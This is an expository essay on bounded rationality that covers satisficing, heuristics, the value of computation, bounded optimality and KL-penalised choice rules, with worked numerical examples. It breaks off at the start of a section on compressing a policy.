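# Bounded Rationality: Modelling Human Choice Under Limits, and Whether It Justifies Learning Agents That Are Not Fully Optimal

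## What bounded rationality says, and what "not fully optimal" can mean

Bounded rationality is choice by an agent with limited time, memory, information and computing power. The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. He wanted to replace the decision-maker of economic theory, who knows every option and calculates perfectly, with one that real people and firms could resemble. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have since developed the idea in different ways, and they do not all mean the same thing by the term.

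### The fully optimal agent

Suppose a woman must sell her house within three days. Each day brings one offer, which she has to accept or refuse before she sees the next: $12,000 with probability 0.5, $16,000 with probability 0.3, or $25,000 with probability 0.2. On the third day she must take whatever comes. (The prices are in the range Simon used in 1955 for a house sale of his own.)

Utility is a number for how much a chooser values an outcome, and here it can simply equal dollars. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes:

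EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

where a is the action and o runs over the outcomes. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that fixes which action an agent takes in each situation. "Accept anything above $15,000" is a policy.

To find the best policy, the seller works backward. The average offer on day three is $15,800, so on day two she should accept $16,000 and refuse $12,000. If the house is still unsold on day two, she can expect $17,700 on average, so on day one she should accept only $25,000. This policy brings in $19,160 on average, the most any policy can. A fully optimal agent is one whose policy attains the highest expected utility possible, however much computation that takes.

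In machine learning, a reward usually takes the place of utility. The reward is a number that the designers arrange for the machine to receive as it acts, and a fully optimal agent maximises the expected total reward. Utility represents what the chooser values, but someone has to write the reward down, and what they write may differ from what they want.

The case for expected utility as a standard rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It assumes three conditions on a person's preferences among gambles. First, she can rank any two gambles, and her rankings never run in a circle. Second, if one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of the better and the worse is as good to her as the one in the middle. Third, mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, does not reverse her preference between them. Anyone who meets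 all three conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility for some utility function. The theorem describes the pattern of her choices but doesn't specify how anyone would compute them.

### Simon's objection, and satisficing

Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* lists what the classical kind of choice requires. The chooser must attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, which leaves no room for consequences that nobody anticipated. She must rank all the outcomes consistently. She must also know which outcome each action leads to, or at least the probabilities. Simon found no evidence that people do this, or can do it, in choices of any complexity. He tried two middle-game positions in chess and estimated that the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a move that led to a clearly won position, rather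 than the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines.

Simon also proposed treating limits on an organism's computation as part of its circumstances, and so as part of the problem it has to solve. He treated them like an animal's top speed, which limits what the animal can do but doesn't make it irrational for not running faster.

His alternative was satisficing: taking the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best. The word itself came a year later, in a 1956 article in which he described a very simple organism that keeps itself alive by such a rule. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reduce his basic procedure to three steps:

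1. Set an aspiration level, the least that will do.
2. Examine options one after another and take the first that reaches the level.
3. If none reaches it within a fixed period, change the level by some amount and go on searching.

The third step keeps the procedure from running forever. In Simon's account, the level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A failed search may also lead the chooser to look for options she had not considered, and the more persistent she is, the more she does this before lowering the level. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, at odds nobody could calculate. They were extremely reluctant to choose from his list and tried to invent safer options. When an option has several aspects, such as a job's salary, climate and prestige, the chooser can set a level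 for each without converting them to a single scale.

A house seller with a fixed aspiration level of $15,000 accepts an offer of $16,000 on day one, which the optimal policy would reject. She averages $18,650 without using any probabilities, which is $510, or under 3 per cent, less than the optimal policy averages. She does this well because $15,000 happens to suit these offers. With a level of $10,000, she would have sold to the first bidder, for an average of $15,800. A satisficer's results therefore depend heavily on how she arrives at her aspiration level.

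Simon saw this, and in an appendix he derived the optimal acceptance price for each day, which equals what the seller can expect from refusing and then continuing optimally. He noted that she could work it out only with virtually complete information about future offers. A seller without that information starts high, watches what comes in, and adjusts. Simon disagreed with the many economists who, from the 1960s on, treated bounded rationality as ordinary maximisation with the cost of search added in. He objected that the chooser does not generally know those costs either. This is a serious objection that any model in which an agent weighs the cost of thinking has to answer.

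Stopping at a threshold can be optimal. In the "secretary problem", a chooser sees candidates in random order, cannot go back to an earlier one, and wants the single best. Her optimal strategy is a form of satisficing in which she learns her threshold from the early candidates. She lets the first 37 per cent go by, then takes the first candidate who is better than all of them.

Some people set prices the way Simon described. Artinger and colleagues report a study of the online used-car market in which nearly all dealers started with a high price and lowered it at fixed intervals until the car sold. Dealers waited less time between cuts where the population was denser and competitors more numerous. A standard equilibrium model fitted the average price and the spread of prices across the market, but the simple rule predicted how individual prices moved. This is good evidence of how dealers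 set prices but weaker evidence that they do it well, since a dealer can respond sensibly to local conditions and still earn less than they could.

### The dispute over heuristics

Simon had relied on what he called casual empiricism. The best-known experiments came from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people estimate probabilities with a few heuristics, or mental short cuts, which are usually quite useful but sometimes produce severe and systematic errors. In one experiment, subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer. Some subjects were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. By Bayes' rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the odds that a given sketch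 describes an engineer should be 5.44 times as high for the first group of subjects, but the two sets of answers were essentially the same. Subjects used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch, but when they read one written to carry no information, they answered one half whichever mix they had been told.

In another question, 95 students had to say which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, records more days in a year on which over 60 per cent of the babies are boys. Of these students, 53 answered that the two would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the larger and the smaller hospital. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, with roughly 55 such days against 25 at the larger one, because the proportion of boys varies more in small samples.

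Simon resisted the common reading of "bounded rationality" as a name for this catalogue of errors. Artinger and colleagues quote his remark that "Bounded rationality is not irrationality." By their account, he studied situations in which the assumptions of the classical theory fail, whereas Tversky and Kahneman took those assumptions to hold and attributed the errors to the people.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer built a research programme on Simon's side of that divide. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) describe rationality as "ecological", meaning a fit between the structure of the mind and the structure of its environment. When the chooser knows every outcome and its probability, Artinger and colleagues accept that optimisation sets the standard and that satisficing typically does worse. But often nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, or the list is too long for any mind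 or machine to find the best option. The only fair test of a rule is then to compare it with other rules, and simple ones sometimes win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of tallying, which counts the points for and against and weights them equally. With small samples, tallying has predicted new cases better than linear regression, which has to estimate a weight for every factor and so fits chance patterns in the data.

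Gigerenzer's argument does not account for every error in the catalogue. The hospital question, for example, has a correct answer that follows from one simple principle about sample size. His argument has more force against concluding from errors on such questions that human judgement is poor in general. To a fair extent, the two camps were studying different problems.

A later group of researchers accepts that the biases are real and asks how much time and computation it would take to remove them. Tversky himself had raised this issue before the dispute began, writing in 1969 that no definitive conclusion about human rationality was possible without considering the effort of evaluating the options. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, develop the idea into the hypothesis of resource rationality, which holds that minds use their limited computing resources about as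 well as they can. One example is anchoring, in which a number a person happens to have in mind influences her later estimate of something else. Lieder (2020), in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, models her as starting from that number and adjusting it step by step. Each step improves the estimate but takes time, so it is often best to stop while the estimate is still biased toward the starting number. The model predicts more bias when time is more valuable and less when errors have worse consequences, and two experiments found this pattern.

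This defence of heuristics differs from Gigerenzer's. He holds that a simple rule can be more accurate, so even someone with time to spare might prefer it. In Lieder's model, the simple process is less accurate but saves enough effort to be worth using. Saving effort doesn't justify all of people's shortfall, however. When Lieder and colleagues compared people's choices among several gambles with the best strategies available at the same cost of looking things up, people were on average at most 88 per cent as resource-rational as they could have been.

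### Three claims under one name

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating three claims. The descriptive claim is that people choose by shortcuts such as satisficing. The normative claim is that a choice is rational if it makes good use of the means the chooser has, even if a chooser without limits would have chosen differently. The engineering claim is that engineers should build machines that choose in this way.

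Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. The car dealers' behavior supports the description, but whether their rule is a good one depends on how it compares with other rules, and whether a machine should use it depends on the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a comparison with arithmetic. The axioms determine which sums are correct, but they do not describe how a child adds, and nobody would teach from them. A good lesson plan needs both the axioms and some knowledge of what children can manage. A recipe for machines likewise needs both a standard and facts about the machine. But engineers partly choose a machine's limits, for instance by buying more memory, while psychologists have to take the brain's limits as given.

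Simon touched on all three in 1955. He put most of his effort into the description, maintained that his definitions might also serve as a standard, and remarked near the end that they might suggest directions for the design of computing equipment, but he didn't argue for that last idea. Computer scientists later argued for it under the name "bounded optimality", which means running the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment.

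### Three ways to fall short

"Not fully optimal" is just as ambiguous. Imagine three people who each accept $16,000 for a house on day one, against the optimal policy.

The first is an owner who does not know the odds of a better offer and cannot find them out by tomorrow. She uses a sensible threshold and does about as well as anyone could with the same information and time. If she had the probabilities and an hour to work through them, she would refuse the current offer.

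Another is an estate agent who knows the odds. The owner has told him to take the first reasonable offer, because she wants a buyer who will actually pay, and price is only a measurable stand-in for that, called a proxy reward. She suspects that some of the highest bidders bid high because they don't intend to complete the purchase. The agent could get a higher price, but she is deliberately holding him back.

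The last is an owner who knows the odds, has the whole afternoon free and has done such sums before, so nothing in his situation excuses a poor choice. He takes the $16,000 because it sounds good next to the $14,000 a neighbour mentioned at breakfast.

An observer who saw only the sale could not tell the three cases apart, but more computing power would affect each differently. It would help the owner with the threshold, and nobody would object. It would make the estate agent's instruction more necessary, because a better search for high bids also finds more of the bidders the owner is worried about. It would not help the owner swayed by his neighbour, who already has all the computing power he needs.

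Lieder and Griffiths draw the space of possible minds as a pyramid, with unlimited minds at the top and a line across it marking the limit of what a brain can do. The best minds below the line are resource-rational, and the rest below it are only bounded. The owner with the threshold belongs near the line, and the owner swayed by his neighbour belongs well below it. The estate agent can't be placed in the pyramid, because minds are ranked in it by how well they serve a goal, and that goal is assumed to be the right one.

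The two shortfalls therefore need different defences. Defending the owner's threshold means showing that her limits are real and that she does nearly as well as they permit. The estate agent's limits are irrelevant to defending the instruction he was given, which depends on showing that price may be the wrong goal and that restraint does less harm than pursuing it would. People who propose learning machines that stop short of the highest reward sometimes argue that humans are often wise to settle for good enough. The question is whether models of limited human choosers give any reason to build such machines, and whether that reason is that the machine cannot compute the best policy or that its designers cannot be sure they have given it the right reward.

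## Modelling a decision maker who pays for thinking

To judge how well the house owner with the threshold uses her limited means, we need a model in which thinking uses up resources. Modellers usually treat each step of thinking as an action with a penalty, which may represent time, effort or electricity and is measured in the same units as the outcomes.

### What a step of thinking is worth

Suppose an agent must choose between option A, worth $5, and option B, worth either $0 or $12. She has all the information she needs to work out B's value, but until she does the calculation, she considers the two values equally likely. These probabilities reflect her unfinished calculation and don't require B to be random.

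If she acts now she should take B, for an expected $6. If she does the sum first, half the time she learns that B is worth $12 and takes it, and otherwise she learns that it is worth nothing and takes A for $5. Her expected payoff is then 0.5 × $12 + 0.5 × $5 = $8.50. This is $2.50 more than if she acts now, so she should do the sum only if it costs less than $2.50.

If the calculation costs $3, her best choice is to take B without doing it. Half the time B pays nothing, and she regrets not taking A, which would have paid $5. That regret doesn't mean she should have thought longer, because always doing the calculation would average $5.50 after its cost, compared with $6 for always taking B without it.

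The value of computation is the expected gain in decision quality from one more step of thinking, minus its cost:

VOC(c) = E[max_a EU(a | result of c)] − max_a EU(a) − cost(c)

where c is the step. The first term is what she expects if she chooses after seeing the result, and the second is what she expects if she chooses now. Before she subtracts the cost, the gain cannot be negative, since she is free to ignore the result. It is zero when no result would change her choice. If B were worth either $5.50 or $6.50, the sum would settle just as much uncertainty as before, but she would take B either way and shouldn't pay a cent for it. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that an agent who picks the computation that removes the most uncertainty can end up with an arbitrarily small fraction of the value on offer.

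### When to stop

The natural stopping rule is to keep thinking while some step has positive value and to act when none does. An agent who applies this rule using the formula above can stop too soon, because the formula looks only one step ahead. Suppose A is worth $9 and B has two parts, each independently worth $0 or $6 with equal chance. Working out the first part alone gains nothing, because even a good result only raises B's expected value to $9, the same as A's. An agent using the one-step rule therefore takes A at once, however little each calculation costs. The agent could instead work out the first part, go on to the second only if the first is worth $6, and take B only if both are. This plan gains $3 a quarter of the time, or 75 cents on average, and takes one and a half calculations on average, so it is worth starting if each calculation costs less than 50 cents.

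The exact rule allows for later steps. Let h be the record of her thinking so far, and V(h) the most she can expect from that point on:

V(h) = max{ max_a EU(a | h), max_c ( E[V(h + result of c)] − cost(c) ) }

The first entry is what she gets by acting now. The second is what she gets by taking the best next step of thinking and continuing optimally from there, after subtracting the penalty for that step. She stops thinking when the first is at least as large as the second. Besides this version with a penalty per step, Tuisov gives one with a fixed budget and one in which she must search until she can prove her answer is best, using as little thinking as possible. All three assume that thinking matters only through the final choice and changes nothing in the outside world.

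*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that the one-step rule can stop too early but never continues when the exact rule would stop. It also proves that the exact rule's expected number of steps is at most the value of knowing everything divided by the cost of a step. For the choice between $5 and the $0-or-$12 gamble, knowing everything is worth $2.50, so at 10 cents a step the agent should average no more than 25 steps.

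A single run can last much longer. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, the other succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, and simulating the second option takes the agent little effort. The exact rule may be to continue as long as the numbers of simulated successes and failures differ by at most one. If successes and failures keep alternating, she can put more effort into deciding than the decision is worth, without having made a mistake at any step.

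### Type II rationality and metareasoning

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1968 that a chess program could control its search in this way. He later called the general idea type II rationality and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." Ordinary, or type I, rationality ignores those costs. With a time limit on each move, a type II rational chess player would run whichever search led to the best move, out of all those it could finish in time.

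Computer scientists call reasoning about one's own reasoning metareasoning. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used it in a program for the board game Othello. The standard method, alpha-beta search, works through the possible moves in a fixed order and skips lines that cannot affect the result. Their program took whichever search step had the highest estimated utility. It soundly beat alpha-beta search while examining significantly fewer positions, although both programs judged positions by the same formula. It did so even though its estimates assumed that looking one step ahead was enough, which Russell and Wefald showed to be untenable in general.

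Many later game programs took their search rules from the mathematics of slot machines, in which a player learns which machine pays best by putting money in. Hay and colleagues argue that this is the wrong model. A pull on a bad machine loses money, so a good gambler soon avoids it. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so a decision maker should be more willing to examine moves that seem poor than a gambler is to play machines that seem poor. The rules they derived from the value of computation did better than the slot-machine rule in one-off choices and in Go.

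### When one sample is enough

The same trade-off can make it best to think very little. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) models a thinker who imagines ways things might turn out, drawn according to their probabilities, and picks the option that does best in most of them. Someone driving to the airport might imagine the traffic on a few possible days, each of which is a sample, before choosing the bridge or the tunnel.

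Suppose each sample favours the right answer 70 per cent of the time. A majority vote of three samples is right if all three favour the right answer (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), so it is right 78.4 per cent of the time. A majority vote of five is right 83.7 per cent of the time. The second and third samples together add 8.4 percentage points, and the fourth and fifth add 5.3.

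Now suppose each sample takes one second. A right answer earns $1, a wrong one earns nothing, and the next decision starts as soon as the last one ends. Average earnings per second are then the chance of being right divided by the time per decision, which is the time needed to act plus one second for each sample.

| Samples per decision | Chance of being right | Hourly earnings if acting takes 5 seconds | Hourly earnings if acting takes 60 seconds |
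|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | $360 | $30.00 |
| 1 | 70% | $420 | $41.30 |
| 3 | 78.4% | $353 | $44.80 |
| 5 | 83.7% | $301 | $46.40 |
| 9 | 90.1% | $232 | $47.00 |

A decision maker earns the most by taking one sample when acting takes 5 seconds, and taking five reduces her income by more than a quarter. If acting takes a minute, a few extra seconds of sampling hardly matter, and her earnings rise until the ninth sample.

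This arithmetic slightly overstates the benefit of thinking. In the model of Vul and colleagues, the samples reflect the thinker's uncertainty, so the most common answer among them can still be wrong. If the bridge is faster on 70 per cent of days like this one, a driver with unlimited samples would always take the bridge and be right 70 per cent of the time. With one sample, she takes the bridge 70 per cent of the time and is right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of days. With three samples, she is right on 61.4 per cent of days.

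She also doesn't know in advance how lopsided the odds are. If she treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the same formula gives an average accuracy of 66.7 per cent with one sample and 70 per cent with three, and the average can't exceed 75 per cent however many samples she takes. Guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, so the first sample provides two thirds of the largest possible gain from sampling. One sample is still best when acting takes 5 seconds, but the best number drops from nine to three when acting takes a minute.

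Sometimes the best number of samples is zero. If sampling and acting each take one second, a thinker with 100 seconds can make 100 guesses and expect $50. If she takes one sample before each decision, she has time for only 50 decisions and must get them all right to earn as much. Penalties for error make sampling worthwhile at shorter action times. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. Letting the thinker stop early when the first samples agree barely changes these numbers.

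The result depends on a steady supply of decisions with modest stakes. The house owner doesn't meet this condition, because she is selling one house and won't miss another sale by thinking for an extra minute. The model also assumes that samples arrive in the right proportions and that each takes a fixed amount of effort, when producing them may be the hard part. Whether people actually think this way is a matter for experiment.

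### Who decides how long to decide?

The agent had to do a second calculation to find out that the calculation about option B was worth $2.50. The second calculation took effort too, so perhaps she should first have calculated whether it was worth doing, and so on without end. Type II rationality avoids this regress only by not counting the effort of choosing what to think about. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), object that this choice also takes time, and that deciding what to compute is often harder than the original decision. Tuisov makes a similar point about the exact stopping equation, which is generally as hard to solve as the search problem it is meant to manage.

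Russell and Subramanian respond by optimising something else. Take a machine M, the set L_M of all programs it can run, and a set **E** of environments with a probability for each. Let V(l, M, **E**) be the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, **E**)

The world keeps changing while a program runs, so time spent deciding whether to think lowers the program's score like any other delay. A program that carefully weighs each step of thought may score lower than one that follows a fixed rule. The comparison is between whole programs, including their overheads, and needs no further level of deliberation to supervise it.

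In chess, for example, a program that searches every line to the end of the game would find the right move in each position, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules. The computer can run that program even though perfect play may be impossible for it, because the definition covers only programs it can run.

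To show that engineers could sometimes construct the best program, Russell and Subramanian analysed a mail-sorting machine that must read the postcode on each letter before the next letter arrives. It runs recognition rules one after another and, when time runs out, uses the answer from the best rule that has finished. In a small example, three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and time is equally likely to run out at any moment within ten seconds. The 7-second rule alone finishes only 30 per cent of the time, so its quality averages 0.21. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule averages 0.25, and no other sequence does better. In a simulation with 40 recognition networks, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7 per cent at the most productive letter rate, with no extra computing power.

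The best program can change with small details of the machine, so they also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, for some constant k, its worst-case performance on a machine k times as fast or with k times the memory is at least as good as any other program's on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments.

This slack lets an agent handle unknown deadlines. The agent runs programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 seconds and so on, one after another. If time runs out just before the 16-second program finishes, about 31 seconds have passed and the best answer so far comes from the 8-second program. The agent has in effect wasted three quarters of its time, which a machine four times as fast would make up for. The standard's weakness is that it sets no upper limit on k. A program that needed a machine a million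 times faster would still qualify, though Russell and Subramanian say they would not be happy with an enormous k.

### What choosing a program leaves open

Someone still has to find the best program. For the 8-megabyte chess computer, the number of candidates is 2 to the power of about 67 million. Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve outside simple families of programs like the mail sorter's, and finding the best program can be harder than any single decision it will make. The program's score doesn't include the effort of finding it, and the definition gives the designer no rule for when to stop searching. The regress has therefore moved from the agent to the designer. It does less harm there because a long search can be justified by the many decisions the program will later make.

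In Lieder and Griffiths' account, people find their decision rules through evolution, childhood development and learning, and usually have one ready when they face a decision. Lieder and Griffiths accept that these processes have limits too, so they don't expect people's rules to be perfectly resource-rational.

This partly answers Simon's objection that a chooser does not generally know how much time and effort a search will take. She need not know this if experience has already taught her rules that keep the effort low. But a designer who wants to calculate the best program must know the machine, the environments and their probabilities, and in a new environment there is little information to support either the inherited rule or the calculation. The designer must also supply the utility function, and if that function is mistaken, the program that scores best on it still counts as bounded-optimal.

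In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) considers a chooser who knows how a piece of evidence was produced but has no table of how probable each state of the world makes it. A drug regulator, for example, may know the trial design and laboratory procedures behind a safety result. Liu proves, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no program can choose optimally on all such evidence in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This holds even when the evidence can take only two forms. The only exception is when one action is best in every state, so the chooser can ignore the evidence.

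Approximating the answer doesn't help if the guarantee has to hold for every piece of evidence. It is also infeasible to guarantee anything better than what a single fixed action achieves. Sampling can meet the weaker aim of coming close to the best average payoff, and does so with high probability if the evidence can take only a limited number of forms.

These are worst-case results, and a regulator may never face the contrived cases where a general method fails. The results are a good reason not to demand perfect optimisation of everyone, but they don't show that any particular shortcut is good.

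### Building a resource-rational model

Lieder and Griffiths turned bounded optimality into a procedure for studying minds. For a single kind of decision, they look for the heuristic h, among those a brain can run, that maximises

E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h]

The cost is what the time and mental effort would have been worth if spent on something else. Their procedure has five steps, and the sampling model can illustrate each of them:

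1. State the problem the mind has to solve and what would count as solving it. Here the thinker has to pick whichever of two answers is more likely to be right.
2. Propose a family of algorithms the mind might use, what their resources cost, and what extra accuracy is worth. Here the family is majority votes over different numbers of samples, at one second per sample and $1 per right answer.
3. Find the algorithm in the family that makes the best trade-off. When acting takes 5 seconds, that is a single sample.
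4. Compare the predictions with what people do. They should draw more samples when acting takes longer.
5. Where the predictions fail, revise the problem or the assumed resources and start again. Stop when the predictions are accurate enough or the model includes all the relevant limits.

The second step carries most of the risk, because a modeller who can freely choose the penalty for thinking can make very different behaviour optimal. For example, if acting takes 5 seconds and each sample is right 70 per cent of the time, the best number of samples is one when each takes a second and nine when each takes a twelfth of a second. A good fit to one set of choices is therefore weak evidence that people are resource-rational. The evidence would be stronger if the modeller measured the penalty separately, or fixed it once and then predicted how choices change with the stakes.

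The fifth step could make matters worse if modellers kept adding limits until the model matched whatever people do, because the model could then never show that anyone thinks badly. Lieder and Griffiths guard against this by letting modellers stop once they have made a reasonable attempt to get people's limits right, even if people still fall well short of the model. They present the procedure as a way to turn assumptions about limits into precise predictions, not as a new standard for judging people.

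The second step also requires the modeller to name the mind's basic operations, which psychologists often don't know. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) instead bases the penalty for thinking on how far the thinking narrows down the options, whatever steps the mind took.

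## Modelling a decision maker who pays for information

Suppose that when a diner at a familiar café doesn't think about her order, she chooses the soup 50% of the time, the sandwich 30% and the curry 20%. These probabilities are her base policy, q. Thinking changes them to new probabilities, p. A second family of models penalises her according to how far p is from q, regardless of the steps of thought that produced the change.

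The usual measure of the move is the KL divergence, which takes its name from the statisticians Kullback and Leibler:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) )

Here a runs over the actions, and the natural logarithm gives an answer in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The divergence is zero when p equals q and grows as p favours actions that were rare under q. The diner picks the p that maximises

Σ p(a) · U(a) − (1/β) · KL(p‖q)

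where U(a) is the utility of action a. The number β is the inverse temperature, a term from physics, and 1/β is the price of one nat in units of utility. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, call the whole expression the free energy and propose it as a replacement for expected utility when an agent's resources are limited.

### The choice rule

At the best p, the diner can gain nothing by shifting a little probability from one dish to another. Differentiating the objective with respect to p(a), with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, gives

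U(a) − (1/β) · [ ln( p(a) / q(a) ) + 1 ] − λ = 0

Only the utility and the logarithm differ between actions, so ln(p(a)/q(a)) must equal βU(a) plus a constant. Therefore

p(a) = q(a) · exp(βU(a)) / Z, with Z = Σ q(b) · exp(βU(b))

where b runs over all the actions and dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. When β is close to 0, a nat costs more than any dish could repay, and the diner keeps to her base policy. As β goes to infinity, information becomes free and she always takes the best action, provided that q gives it some chance. An action with a base probability of zero stays at zero for every β.

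If the base policy gives every action the same probability, q cancels and p(a) is proportional to exp(βU(a)). This is Boltzmann-rational choice, which economists call the logit rule and computer scientists call softmax. For a given β, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their utilities. A value of β can be interpreted only if the units of utility are known, because doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β.

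### A choice among three dishes

Let the soup be worth 0, the sandwich 1 and the curry 2. With β = 1, the diner multiplies her base probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 2.793, gives the probabilities in the third row below.

| β | Soup | Sandwich | Curry | Expected utility | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
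| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

The first small departure from habit adds a lot of utility for little information. Moving from the base policy to the β = 0.5 policy adds 0.33 to expected utility and requires 0.08 nats, while moving from the β = 2 policy to full maximising adds 0.24 and requires another 0.69 nats. If each nat reduces utility by one unit, the diner's best policy gives her a net utility of 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03. Always ordering the curry would give her 0.39, which is less than the 0.70 she gets by following the base policy.

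Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, use a fixed limit on information instead of a penalty. Their agent maximises expected utility while keeping the average KL divergence within that limit. The choice rule is the same, with β set so that the average divergence equals the limit.

A price on information and a fixed budget for it can explain a single choice equally well, but they predict different behaviour when the stakes change. If every dish becomes twice as valuable, a diner who pays one unit per nat uses more information and orders the curry 80 per cent of the time instead of 53. A diner with a budget of 0.32 nats cannot use any more, so she still orders it 53 per cent of the time.

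### Where the logarithm comes from

Ortega and colleagues derive the penalty from random search. Their agent draws possibilities at random from a large set until one falls in a smaller target set. They assume that the difficulty of the search depends continuously on the target's probability and on nothing else, that the difficulties of two successive stages of narrowing down add up, and that less likely targets are harder. Only the negative logarithm of the probability, times a positive constant, meets all three conditions. A target with probability 0.2, such as the curry, takes five draws on average, and ln 5 is the 1.61 nats in the table's last row.

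The diner can also follow the rule without calculating Z or comparing the whole menu. She draws a dish at random according to q and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(a) − U*)), where U* is the utility of the best dish. If she rejects it, she draws again. At β = 1 she accepts the curry whenever she draws it, the sandwich 37 per cent of the time and the soup 14 per cent, and she needs 2.65 draws on average. Ortega and colleagues prove that this procedure produces exactly the probabilities p.

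The procedure is satisficing with a random element, and it has the weakness Simon saw in his own version. The diner needs to know how good the best dish is before she has found it. If she sets U* too high, she still gets the right probabilities, but more slowly, while setting it too low makes the probabilities wrong.

The theory does not require the decision maker to weigh the effort of thinking. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) describes an agent that tries to maximise utility and runs out of resources. To an outside observer, the interrupted agent appears to trade utility against information. This avoids the regress of deciding how long to decide, and it answers Simon's objection that choosers don't know how much effort a search will take. But not every interrupted search produces the choice probabilities given by the formula.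 For example, a diner who reads the menu from the top and has to order after two dishes will never choose the third, however good it is.

### When the payoffs are unknown

In the American economist Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention, the chooser does not know what her options are worth and has limited capacity to find out. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, apply the theory to choices from a finite list. Instead of fixing the chooser's capacity, they subtract λ from her payoff for each nat of information she gathers. She starts with probabilities for the possible states of the world, decides what evidence to gather, looks at it, and takes the action that then seems best.

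She pays λ times the expected fall in her entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ P ln P over the states. Matějka and McKay motivate this by supposing that she learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each, since the expected number of questions she needs is proportional to the fall in entropy. She is free to ask about anything, so she learns what bears on her choice and ignores the rest. They prove that, when the true payoffs are v₁, v₂ and so on, she takes action i with probability

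Pᵢ(v) = Pᵢ⁰ · exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ⁰ · exp(vⱼ/λ)

This is the diner's rule with β = 1/λ and P⁰ as the base policy. Here P⁰ is the chooser's own average probability of taking each action across all the states, and she determines it as part of finding the best strategy instead of being given it in advance. If nothing distinguishes the actions before she investigates, P⁰ is the same for every action and her choices are Boltzmann-rational. Economists had long used that rule. One standard derivation adds random noise with a particular distribution to every utility, but Matějka and McKay note that nobody had given a clear economic or psychological reason for that distribution.

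An example in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (Genewein and Braun, 2013) shows how much the source of the base policy matters. An agent faces one of two equally likely tasks. Two of its four actions are specialised, each worth 1 in one task and 0 in the other. A third is worth 0.7 in both tasks, and the fourth is worth 0 in both.

At β = 100, the agent matches the specialised action to the task. At β = 1, it ignores the task and always takes the 0.7 action, because the best it could do with the specialised actions is earn 0.73 on average and use 0.11 nats, for a net 0.62. An agent at β = 1 with a fixed base policy that treats the four actions alike would do worse than with either of these strategies, because it would take an action worth nothing 30 per cent of the time.

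The optimised base policy matches the agent's average behaviour. With this base policy, the KL divergence averaged over situations is the mutual information between situation and action, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the situation. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2025) shows that any other base policy adds a second penalty, equal to the divergence of the agent's average behaviour from that base policy. If the base policy is a habit that gradually adapts to the agent's past actions, and the environment stays the same, this second penalty shrinks toward zero.

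### Compressing a policy

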